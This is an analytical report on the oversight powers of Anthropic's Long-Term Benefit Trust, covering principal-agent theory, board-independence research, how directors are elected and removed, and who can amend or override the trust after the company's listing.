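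An informed principal picks her own favorite project, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favorite, and the principal approves it because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e the probability that the agent is.

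| Principal informed (E) | Agent informed (e) | Principal decides | Agent in effect decides | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 35% | 15% |

In the first row, the agent gets his way 81% of the time even though he has no right to decide. If the principal becomes informed half the time, the agent's share falls to 45%. This assumes that the agent works as hard as before, but in the full model he works less because the principal will overrule him more often. The third row shows what could happen if the agent's chance of being informed fell to 0.7. He would decide less often, but there would also be more cases in which nobody knew enough to act.

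Closer oversight doesn't always discourage effort in this way. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone already knows what misconduct looks like and closer checks make people behave better. Anthropic's safety work includes both kinds of problem. Executives might hide a known flaw, which calls for checks, but staff also have to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which takes initiative.

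The less the agent's interests match the principal's, the more she gains from being informed. Suppose the agent's favorite project gives her 90% as much as her own favorite. With e at 0.9, raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 increases her expected payoff from 83% to 91% of the maximum, before subtracting the effort of becoming informed. If the agent's favorite gives her only 20% as much, the same change raises her payoff from 26% to 59%.

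Anthropic expects safety and commercial success to be compatible most of the time, so the trustees' knowledge might make little difference in most years but a great deal in the rare cases when the two conflict. But the model also implies that a principal investigates less when she trusts the agent more. Trustees who had agreed with the executives for years could therefore be poorly informed when a serious disagreement arose.

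### How far the trust fits the model

Like the principal, the trustees oversee people who know more than they do, and they have limited time to catch up. Aghion and Tirole show that when the principal can investigate only after receiving a proposal, a shorter deadline leads her to check it less thoroughly. They note that company directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report for lack of time. A trustee who first heard about a new model a few days before its release would be in a similar position.

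When several overseers share the work, each has less reason to investigate if the others might do it. Five trustees, for example, could each assume that another had read the appendix. But having more people looking can also improve the odds that someone finds a problem.

However, the trust lacks the formal authority that the model gives the principal. If E is 1, the formula gives the agent no control, because a fully informed principal always makes the decision herself. At Anthropic, the executives could release an AI model even if the trustees knew everything about it. The trust controls board seats, so the trustees' knowledge affects a release only if directors act on it. The 81% and 45% in the table therefore do not measure the trust's control over releases.

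A variant that Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation" fits the trust better. The agent can start a project without approval. The principal can stop it later, but only at a high cost, so the principal steps in only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and a proxy fight, in which stockholders try to vote out a company's directors.

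If the trustees replaced directors, they could face a public dispute, lose experienced people, and risk stockholders changing the trust in response. The variant suggests that the trustees would put up with decisions they mildly disliked and act only in extreme cases, which is roughly what Anthropic intended. But they would need strong evidence that a case was extreme before risking those consequences. The new directors would then have to reverse the decision, and by that time the model might already have done harm.

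The trust does have formal authority in one case. It can withhold approval when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can use such a power to get information. If she knows that some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules those projects out.

This works only with "hard" information, which the recipient can check. A test score with its raw data is fairly hard, while a judgment that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" is much softer. Trustees with a right to refuse approval could insist on the raw data or an outside review before agreeing to a release. Trustees with only a right to information can ask for the same things, but the release doesn't have to wait for an answer.

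### What a chief executive tells a tougher board

How likely the trustees are to be informed also depends on what management chooses to tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who is 90% likely to be informed wants a better-informed principal only if he expects her preferred project to give him more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own. Otherwise he prefers to keep her uninformed, because she might overrule him. If she cannot overrule him, he gains from keeping her informed.

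Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, study this problem for boards that both advise and monitor a chief executive. A better-informed board gives better advice, which the chief executive likes, but it also monitors more intensively, which he doesn't. In a working paper with the same title, Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the model step by step:

1. Stockholders choose how independent the board will be.
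2. The company faces an unusual decision. The chief executive learns something relevant, which the board may not know, and chooses whether to share it.
3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how intensively to monitor him.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers. If it fails, the chief executive chooses and the board can only advise him.

In this model, independent boards monitor the chief executive more closely because their members' careers depend less on him. He can foresee this when he decides what to share. If the board is too independent, he tells it nothing new, and both its advice and its monitoring get worse. Stockholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board.

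A board may find it hard to solve the problem by punishing a chief executive who keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira note that directors spend limited time at the company and may not know what information they need. Directors also can't easily tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

This is a serious problem for any monitor that relies on management's reports. The trustees advise Anthropic and also choose most of the directors who oversee its chief executive, so he has reasons both to confide in them and to be careful about what he says. Anthropic's policy requires him to share risk reports, but it has much less effect on what he says in a briefing, such as whether he mentions a doubt that isn't in the report. If the trustees used a candid remark against management, management might be less candid with them afterward.

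The trust's lack of power over releases may help it get information, because executives have less to lose by discussing a model's weaknesses with trustees who cannot block it. A full veto would make the trustees' knowledge more useful, but executives might tell them less in informal conversations. Channels that bypass management also weaken executives' incentive to withhold information, since they gain little by hiding something that the trustees will probably hear from a director or an outside evaluator.

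Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the two roles, as some European countries do with a supervisory board alongside a management board. The chief executive can then talk freely to his advisers without helping his monitors. The trust could similarly leave most of the advice to some trustees and most of the scrutiny to others, but this would work only if the advisers didn't pass on what they heard. In the model, however, a single board achieves the best outcome for stockholders more often than a divided one.

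These theoretical results depend on assumptions about what chief executives want. An executive who shares the trustees' concern about catastrophic risk has less reason to hide such risk from them. But the trustees most need the truth when the executive's interests differ from theirs.

### Outside directors and the cost of information

Such theories are hard to test by comparing companies with different boards. A company in trouble might appoint more outside directors, for example, which would make those directors look harmful even if they were helping. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest in a survey of the research that the results of many board studies reflect both how companies choose directors and what those directors then do.

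Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, reduced this problem by using a change in the law. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed American companies could have only independent directors on their audit committees, and stock exchange rules soon required most boards to have an independent majority. The researchers could therefore compare companies that already complied with those that had to add outsiders whether or not they were doing well.

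An early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), describes a sample of 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. It rates a company as harder for outsiders to learn about if few stock analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts were far off, or if those forecasts differed widely from one another.

Adding outside directors neither helped nor hurt on average, but this average combined two opposite effects. The table shows the draft's estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors. Return on assets is a year's earnings as a share of the company's assets, and Tobin's Q compares the company's market value with the book value of its assets.

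| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
| High | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

The published article reports the same pattern. The draft was labeled rough, so its numbers are best read as approximate effect sizes. The boards may also have changed less than the figures suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) points out that some companies reclassified directors, and that a chief executive can find ways to limit changes he doesn't want. A board gained less independence if its company met the new rules partly by relabeling people.

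*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011), a law professor's review, found no solid evidence that independent directors add value in general. Eleven of Enron's fourteen directors were independent when the company failed. Tung thought that differences in how hard information is to get might help explain this, but also considered whether the usual definition of independence was too narrow.

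He describes a study in which Hwang and Kim looked for shared backgrounds between chief executives and their formally independent directors at Fortune 100 companies. These included attending the same university at about the same time, military service, and coming from the same region. Directors who shared important parts of their background with the chief executive were worse monitors on several measures. The trust's ban on owning Anthropic stock does not address such ties, though choosing trustees from outside the AI safety field may help.

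The results of Duchin and colleagues suggest that the trust's independence could do harm if the trustees are poorly informed. Trustees who misread a risk report might replace a good director or press the company to focus on the wrong danger. Making information easier to obtain and check, for example by hiring technical staff, could therefore matter as much as making the trustees more independent.

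### Directors with too many commitments

Even information that is easy to get takes time to read. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called an outside director "busy" if the director sat on three or more boards, and a board busy if at least half of its outside directors were. About 52% of the outside directors were busy.

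Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their book values. Their boards were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. When most outside directors were busy, forced departures of chief executives were not significantly linked to company performance, even if outsiders dominated the board.

Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left, which suggests that investors also saw busy directors as a problem. In December 2000, the Wall Street Journal reported that Elaine Chao, who sat on six boards, would join President-elect George W. Bush's cabinet. All six companies' shares rose, by an average of 3.8% more than expected over two days. Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge that investors may also have hoped to benefit from her new political influence.

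An earlier study by Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard found no relation between a company's market value and the average number of boards its directors sat on. Fich and Shivdasani argue that the average is a poor measure, because one director with eight seats can raise it even when several others have only one. The earlier study also compared companies in a single year, while Fich and Shivdasani followed them over several years, which let them account for lasting differences between companies. The disagreement shows that the result depends partly on how researchers define "busy".

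Fich and Shivdasani did not conclude that companies should limit how many outside board seats their directors hold. Directors with several seats often have valuable experience and a reputation to protect, and the prospect of more seats can motivate directors to monitor well.

The findings apply only loosely to the trustees. Fich and Shivdasani counted seats at publicly traded companies and left out charities and other nonprofits, so a trustee who ran a large charity would not count as busy. Running an organization probably takes more time than sitting on a third board, but the study didn't test this. The finding about dismissals is the most relevant because the trust can change Anthropic's leadership only through directors who are willing to act, though it applies more directly to those directors than to the trustees.

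### From profits to catastrophic risk

These studies measure profits, share prices and dismissals, none of which shows whether a board is good at preventing catastrophes. A company's share price reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, but leaves out most of the harm to other people, which is why Anthropic created the trust. A director who delayed a dangerous model might lower the company's profits for the year, which would count as poor performance in these studies.

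Catastrophes are also too rare to show which overseers are doing well, whereas directors get feedback on profits every quarter. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and better oversight would halve that. Over ten years, a board with the weaker oversight would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and a board with the better oversight about 95%. Both would probably have a clean record, and the weaker board might take its record as proof that its methods worked.

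The measure of information costs used by Duchin and colleagues also doesn't suit Anthropic well. It would class Anthropic as easy for outsiders to understand if many analysts followed the company and predicted its earnings well. But analysts can forecast earnings accurately while knowing little about whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

The most transferable finding is that independence helps when outsiders can easily learn about a company and can hurt when they can't. It doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and it may apply more strongly to catastrophic risk, where the evidence is more technical and mistakes take longer to come to light. Researchers could test this more directly by studying smaller failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, and recording how often outside overseers found them before the company's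 staff did.

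## Electing and removing directors

The trustees' main power is choosing directors, and they gained it in stages. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by 2027 at the latest.

### How the trust filled its seats

The trust started with one seat out of five. It seems to have gained a second in July 2024 and a third that November, but the evidence for these dates is weak because they come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that marks them as unverifiable. The table matches seats to directors in the order they joined.

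| Trust's seat | Right to elect began | First director | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | Up to a year |
| Second | July 2024 (unverified) | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 (unverified) | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | About 15 months |
| Fourth | Unknown | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | Unknown |

The 15-month delay may make the trustees look slower than they were. Before Liddell joined, the directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Kreps, Hastings and Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat. If the trust had three of five seats and the investors had one, the other stockholders would have only one, yet both Amodeis were directors. The trust may not have had its third seat yet, one of the Amodeis may have held it, or Anthropic may already have added seats to the board.

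Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, was the first director the trust chose. Hastings followed a year later (Advanced Television, 2025, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*). Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment on 13 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and Narasimhan's on 14 April, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

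When Narasimhan joined, directors chosen by the trust held four of the board's seven seats, but Kreps resigned in May, so their majority lasted less than seven weeks. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect during that time, on 29 April, promising the trustees regular briefings and outside reviews on request. The new majority may have helped bring about these changes, but Anthropic had probably started drafting them before Narasimhan joined.

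loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a replacement before the listing. That leaves six known directors:

| Director | Main role | Who fills the seat since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | General stockholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and chair of the board | General stockholder vote |
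| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | General stockholder vote |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief and White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust, with a board committee's consent |

The listing also changed how Anthropic fills Razavi's seat. Investors with voting preferred stock used to elect her separately, but the seat now depends on the general vote, in which Founder LLC has a majority. The founders gained that majority late in the preparations for the listing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, notes that the first draft had no founder share. Razavi therefore can no longer oppose the founders without risking her seat.

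### The seventh seat

Anthropic states on the cover of its October prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will form a majority of the board. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception. Financial Express found that the trust had the same power in the revised prospectus.

According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors on its own and nominates a seventh. The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to seat or remove that seventh director, and the story says the founders are expected to control the committee.

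Both descriptions are accurate if a Class T director holds the seventh seat. The trust then fills four of the seven seats but controls only three by itself. This also fits Popular AI's reading of the prospectus, in which the trust and Founder LLC can "collectively" elect every director.

The Associated Press paraphrased the rule, and the rule's exact wording could matter a great deal. It is unclear whether the committee needs a good reason to refuse a candidate, how long it has to answer, or what happens if the committee and the trustees never agree.

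The rule may be new. When loops described the September charter, the trust had four seats and there was no mention of a committee's consent. Anthropic may have added the rule for the listing, or the rule may already have been in the unpublished voting agreement. If it was new, the trust lost its power to choose a majority on its own just as Anthropic took on public investors.

Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, but its other members are unconfirmed. Only two founders are directors, so they can form a majority only if the committee has three members or fewer. On a larger committee, they would need an ally such as Razavi.

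Boards usually choose their committees by majority vote. The trust's three directors therefore need a fourth vote to change the committee, but the trust cannot fill its fourth seat without the committee's consent. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws set the committee's membership in some other way, the three directors could change it only by persuading another director.

There is a reasonable case for requiring consent. A trust that could replace a majority of the board overnight could cause a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. A director acceptable to both sides would keep either side from controlling the board alone. The trust also couldn't remove that director over a single vote, so he or she would be freer to judge each dispute on its merits.

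But the rule favors the founders. Founder LLC can choose three directors without asking the trust. If the seventh seat is empty, the trust loses its majority while executives keep running the company as before, so a founder-controlled committee could benefit from rejecting candidates. The trustees could respond by saying publicly that the committee had rejected a good candidate, if their agreements with the company allow it.

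### Who breaks a tie

Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether this rule stayed in force after the listing. Boston 25 News calls the seventh director's vote potentially tie-breaking, which is compatible with the rule because a seventh director would decide a 3–3 split on a full board, and the chief executive would decide one if the seat were empty.

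A tie-breaking vote makes little difference when the trust's directors want to block a proposal. Under Delaware's default rule, a proposal needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so a tie defeats it.

The tie-breaking vote matters much more when management needs the board's approval, as it does to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. Three trust-elected directors could block a weaker policy with a 3–3 vote, but if the September rule still applies, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie and pass it. The trust is better protected when a risk report makes a marginal-risk argument, because the report then needs the trust's approval. The trustees could refuse it even if Amodei broke a tie on the board.

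### When the trustees reject a risk report

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in ten days. Its executives have approved a risk report that rates the danger as low, but the trustees conclude the rating is wrong. The seventh board seat is empty, and the Amodeis and Razavi support the release.

The trustees have no direct veto in this case, because the executives consider the risk low and don't rely on a marginal-risk argument. The charter's notice provision wouldn't help the trustees either.

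The trustees can demand the raw test results and an outside review, but neither demand requires Anthropic to delay the release. Unless the executives agree to wait, a review that takes the full 30 days could arrive almost three weeks after the release.

The trustees would therefore have to ask their three directors to propose that the board stop the release. The table shows the possible outcomes of the vote.

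| Situation | To stop | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat empty, all three trust-elected directors agree | 3 | 3 | Release goes ahead |
| Seat empty, one of the three disagrees | 2 | 4 | Release goes ahead |
| Seat empty, the trust replaces the one who disagreed | 3 | 3 | Release goes ahead |
| Seat empty, one stockholder-elected director changes sides | 4 | 2 | Board stops the release |
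| Seat filled, the seventh director supports the release | 3 | 4 | Release goes ahead |
| Seat filled, the seventh director opposes the release | 4 | 3 | Board stops the release |

The trust can get at most three votes by choosing and replacing its own directors. The fourth has to come from either the seventh director, whom the committee must also accept, or someone whose seat depends on the founders. If the trust could fill all four of its seats freely, it could stop the release even if every other director disagreed.

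Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a story carried by Boston 25 News that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority."

### How fast the trust could replace a director

The legal steps for replacing one of the trust's directors could take less than a day. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting, and remove directors without cause. When a class of stock elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The trust holds the only Class T share, so once the trustees agreed, they could sign a document removing one of their three directors and electing someone else, and the founders' general vote could not prevent it. However, Anthropic's charter could require a slower process, and the unpublished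 trust agreement may specify how many trustees must agree.

Removing directors could become harder if Anthropic moves to staggered terms, which it plans to do, according to KSL. Under staggered terms, usually only some directors come up for election each year, and Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic describes the trust as able to remove directors, so the charter may well contain an exception for it. Without one, the trust might have to wait until a director's term ends.

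Finding a replacement will probably take much longer than the paperwork. By early October, the trust had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. To act within ten days, the trustees would need a list of people who had already agreed to serve and knew enough about Anthropic to be useful immediately.

A new director could not promise to vote as the trustees wished. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so they have to consider the evidence and decide for themselves. If the trust chose someone only because they had promised to stop the release, stockholders might argue in court that the director had never exercised independent judgment.

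Removal is most useful against a director who generally neglects safety, because the trustees can replace that director before a crisis. The threat of removal can also give directors a reason to listen to the trustees, and executives may prefer a short delay to a public fight over the board.

The listing has made such a fight harder to hide. American listed companies must generally report a director's departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement. A Class T director who couldn't win a vote could therefore warn the public by resigning. The trust would then have to find a replacement quickly to avoid losing a vote on the board.

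### Why the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so trustees who lost confidence in Dario Amodei would have to persuade directors to do it.

With the seventh seat empty and the same three directors on each side, the proposal would fail 3–3. Amodei would have an obvious conflict of interest and presumably couldn't break the tie, but he wouldn't need to. But if he stayed out of the meeting, the trust's directors would win 3–2.

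Dismissing Amodei as chief executive could be easier than stopping one of his releases, but only if he agreed not to take part in the vote. Delaware law doesn't generally require directors to abstain from votes on their own jobs. Even if dismissed, he could remain a director, because Founder LLC has the decisive say over his seat. The founders and employees might also respond by using their votes to overrule the trust.

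### Late appointments and few safety specialists

The trust was slow to appoint directors, which weakened it at important moments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the same month that Hastings joined the board, so Kreps may have been the only director chosen by the trust while the company prepared that release. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, Liddell had been on the board for 11 days, and the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats.

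Anthropic met its four-year deadline more than a year early, but its announcements did not include a reason why the earlier appointments took so long. The delay may have been because the trust had only three members when its second and third board seats seem to have become available. Three members would have had less time to search than a full trust, and a director who can stand up to a chief executive is worth waiting for. But the trust has fewer votes on the board while it waits, and loops urged it in October to fill the vacant seat.

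The trust also hasn't chosen an AI safety researcher for any of its seats. Explaining the choice of Hastings, Shah, the trust's chair, praised his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings ran Netflix for over 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. He had given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television.

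Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper before working in the White House. He argued that how people govern a transformative technology matters as much as the technology itself. Anthropic said that Narasimhan, who trained as a physician, had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

There are good reasons to appoint Hastings and Liddell. Hastings has led a large company through rapid change, and Liddell has managed the finances of three large companies. They may also find it easier to say no to Dario Amodei than would a researcher whose field depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

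But their experience doesn't explain why the trust has left out technical expertise altogether. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about automated research in 2026, a director with a safety background could have told the others which side had the better evidence.

The vacant seat would suit a specialist in AI safety. The founders have backgrounds in the field and might welcome one, but they might also prefer someone who already shares their views. The trustees should therefore look for a researcher with no close ties to the founders, even if the nominating committee takes longer to agree.

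## How the trust's powers can be changed or ended

Anthropic gave stockholders a way to change the trust without the trust's consent, so trustees who want to replace a director have to consider how stockholders might respond. Before Anthropic's listing, such a change generally required votes from both founders and private investors. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees make it after the listing. The people who can override the trustees therefore include the executives the trustees oversee.

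### The amendment rules from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders, or with the board until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the change alone. The same rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main agreements between the trust and the company.

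The board route probably had an end date because the trustees would otherwise have been negotiating with directors they had chosen, and could have enlarged their own powers without asking stockholders.

The stockholders' route is the "failsafe". Anthropic argued that people rarely get a structure like this right on the first try. It planned to raise the vote required to use the failsafe as it gained experience and the stakes grew.

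Neither account gave percentages, but the charter did. Zach Stein-Perlman, of the AI Lab Watch project, obtained it from the State of Delaware and quoted the rule in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could meet the required threshold in either of two ways:

| Test | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
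| By total | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Private investors held the preferred stock, and Series A was an early funding round. Both tests excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the test by total also excluded any votes attached to the trust's Class T stock.

The date of the increase depended on fundraising. Under the charter, as quoted in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust's phase-in would end on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The phase-in ended in November 2024. TIME, which had also seen the charter, gave the same month for the trust's right to a third seat. The higher thresholds followed a year later.

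### An override before the listing

The number of votes each group held isn't public, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose there were 1,000 general votes, of which the founders had 300, Series A investors 100, other preferred investors 400, and employees and other holders of common stock 200.

| Test | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By group | 151 + 51 + 201 = 403 votes | 225 + 50 + 300 = 575 votes |
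| By total | 750 votes | 850 votes |

In this example, about 40% of the votes could have met the earlier threshold, depending on who held them. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public description, which mentioned only "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman said the description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule, but thought it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

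From November 2025, any founders who together held more than a quarter of the founders' stock could block the test by group. If all seven held equal amounts, two would have been enough. In the example, four founders could also have blocked the test by total, because they would have had 171 votes and needed 151.

Changing the trust's rights in the charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. At first this gave the trustees little protection, because Jay Kreps was the only director the trust had chosen, and the others could have approved a change without him if they all agreed. After Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, the board had five directors and a change needed four votes, so Kreps and Hastings together could have blocked one.

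But Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the trust agreement had a similar rule. He expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from that agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### What the September 2026 charter allowed

Anthropic revised the charter several times before the listing. By 2025, it had added a rule that certain matters listed in a private agreement with investors could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. The trust's planned majority of three directors out of five, or 60%, would have fallen just short of that threshold. loops found that the September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, but thought the investors' agreement probably still gave their director some powers.

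The September charter let Anthropic convert the Class T share into an ordinary common share, which would end the trust's power to elect directors. Conversion required the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

Stein-Perlman had read the earlier charter similarly. He wrote in a footnote that the Class T stock seemed to last forever unless the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers in the meantime. He said this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside because it conflicted with the rule on stockholder votes.

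Delaware law makes the reading more plausible. If a charter amendment would harm the rights of a class of stock, that class must generally approve it in a separate vote. The trust holds all the Class T stock, so it would have to approve an amendment that took away its power.

Stockholders could still override the trust without breaking the charter. If the trust agreement allows it, a large enough group of them could amend that agreement to replace the trustees or require them to consent. The trust would then give the consent that the charter requires for converting its share. This would fit Morley and colleagues' account of a single set of rules for all the documents.

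A merger might also remove the trust's powers. Delaware courts have allowed mergers to eliminate the rights of a class of stock when the charter did not clearly give that class a vote on mergers. The board would normally have to approve the merger first, so the directors the trust elected could try to stop it.

### When the trust agreement became public

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for about three years. In early October 2026, loops asked the company to publish it along with the voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

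The trust agreement seems to have become public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, including five charter and bylaw documents. The last two exhibits are "the trust and founder agreements".

The list contains a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Voting agreements between a private company and its investors usually end when the company goes public, so the voting agreement may no longer apply.

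### How the founders gained voting control

Reports of the founders' plan for extra votes appeared in September 2026. Weinberg and Pau of The Information wrote that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes, and that the founders owned small stakes compared with those of other technology founders. Anthropic justified the plan in its draft prospectus, quoted by The Straits Times, by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

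The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven founders add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or about 9% of the company at the offering price and Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. The Class F share lets four of the seven founders win a general vote by themselves, which would otherwise have required the support of many other stockholders.

Whether the trust had to agree to this change is unconfirmed, but it was probably entitled to notice, because the Class F share carries more than half the vote. If the charter's five-day notice clause was still in force and covered newly issued shares, Anthropic had to tell the trustees before giving the share to Founder LLC.

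Anthropic probably didn't need the trust's consent as a stockholder to create the Class F share, because the share reduced the voting weight of investors and employees, and the trust had no general vote to lose. But the rule that a board committee must consent to the seventh director narrows the trust's own right to elect directors. Anthropic probably needed the trust's vote if it added that rule in the same amendment.

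The trust's directors were in a stronger position to block the amendment. A charter amendment needs the board's approval, and Anthropic appears to have had six directors at the time, three of them chosen by the trust. A 3–3 vote would have failed unless Dario Amodei could break the tie, and he had an obvious conflict of interest in a vote on his own power. If all six directors voted, at least one of the trust's three must have supported the amendment.

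They may have had good reasons. Founder control protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases, and it would make a hostile takeover very difficult. But it also gave more power to the people the trust was supposed to check. There is no public record of how the trustees or their directors weighed these effects.

### Who can override the trust since the listing

The old test by group could hardly have continued unchanged, because preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company goes public. In its October prospectus, Anthropic gives the employees' Class E stock a vote only on "certain limited matters". Thezvi interprets these as including changes to the trust.

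The exact percentages matter, and they should be in the charter and trust agreement that Anthropic filed. The calculation here assumes that an override requires Founder LLC's approval and a simple majority of the Class E votes:

| Who votes | Votes in the example | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC's members | 7 | 4 |
| Employees with Class E stock | 1,000 | 501 |
| Public investors | Not counted | None |

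Four founders and employees with just over half the Class E votes could then change the trust. If the rule required 75% of the Class E votes, they would need 750 votes, and holders of a quarter of the employee votes plus one could block the change.

Public investors would have much more influence if Anthropic had kept the 85% test. Founder LLC would provide 50.1 percentage points, and the other 34.9 would have to come from Class A holders, who have 49.9. Those 34.9 points are about 70% of the Class A votes, or roughly two-thirds of the Class A votes the founders don't own. Dario Amodei might control some of the votes the founders don't own, because Rijo reports that two charities have given him irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

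According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Early employees with large holdings probably have the most votes. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

There is a good case for giving employees this role. They know more about the company's models than outside investors do, many joined because of its mission, and they won't keep the money from shares they have pledged. They can also refuse to help the founders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, although they had no formal vote, helped force the board to take Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees may be able to settle a similar dispute in an orderly way.

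However, the founders manage these employees. A senior researcher who votes to protect the trust may be voting against the executives who set her budget and decide whether she is promoted. She would be freer to disagree if the vote were secret and an outside firm counted it.

The purpose of the failsafe has also changed. Morley and colleagues said in 2023 that it was meant to protect stockholders from the trustees. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can use it without asking the investors who provided most of the money.

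### If the founders' share or the trust's share ends

If the number of eligible founders falls below three and doesn't recover, the founders' share ends about 18 months later. Class E stock expires at the same time, according to thezvi, so this way of overriding the trust should end too. He expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Anthropic would also switch to a staggered board at that point. Reuters reports in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the directors would be split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. With seven seats, the groups would probably have three, two and two members. This would slow a takeover, because a new majority of Class A holders could not replace all of its directors in one election.

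Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to The Standard, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission came to hold the Class T stock.

Those provisions would be a weak substitute for the trust, because they leave the directors so much discretion. They may also be easy to remove. Since 2020, Delaware has generally let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one with the board's approval and a simple majority vote of its stock, unless its charter requires a larger vote.

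The founders would probably gain the most from ending the Class T stock while they still hold the Class F share. If the trust's four seats became subject to the general vote, Founder LLC could choose all seven directors.

### Who can sue to enforce the trust

Overriding the trustees changes what the trust can do, while someone who sues them asks a court to make them follow the existing rules. The court might order them to act or, in a serious case, remove them.

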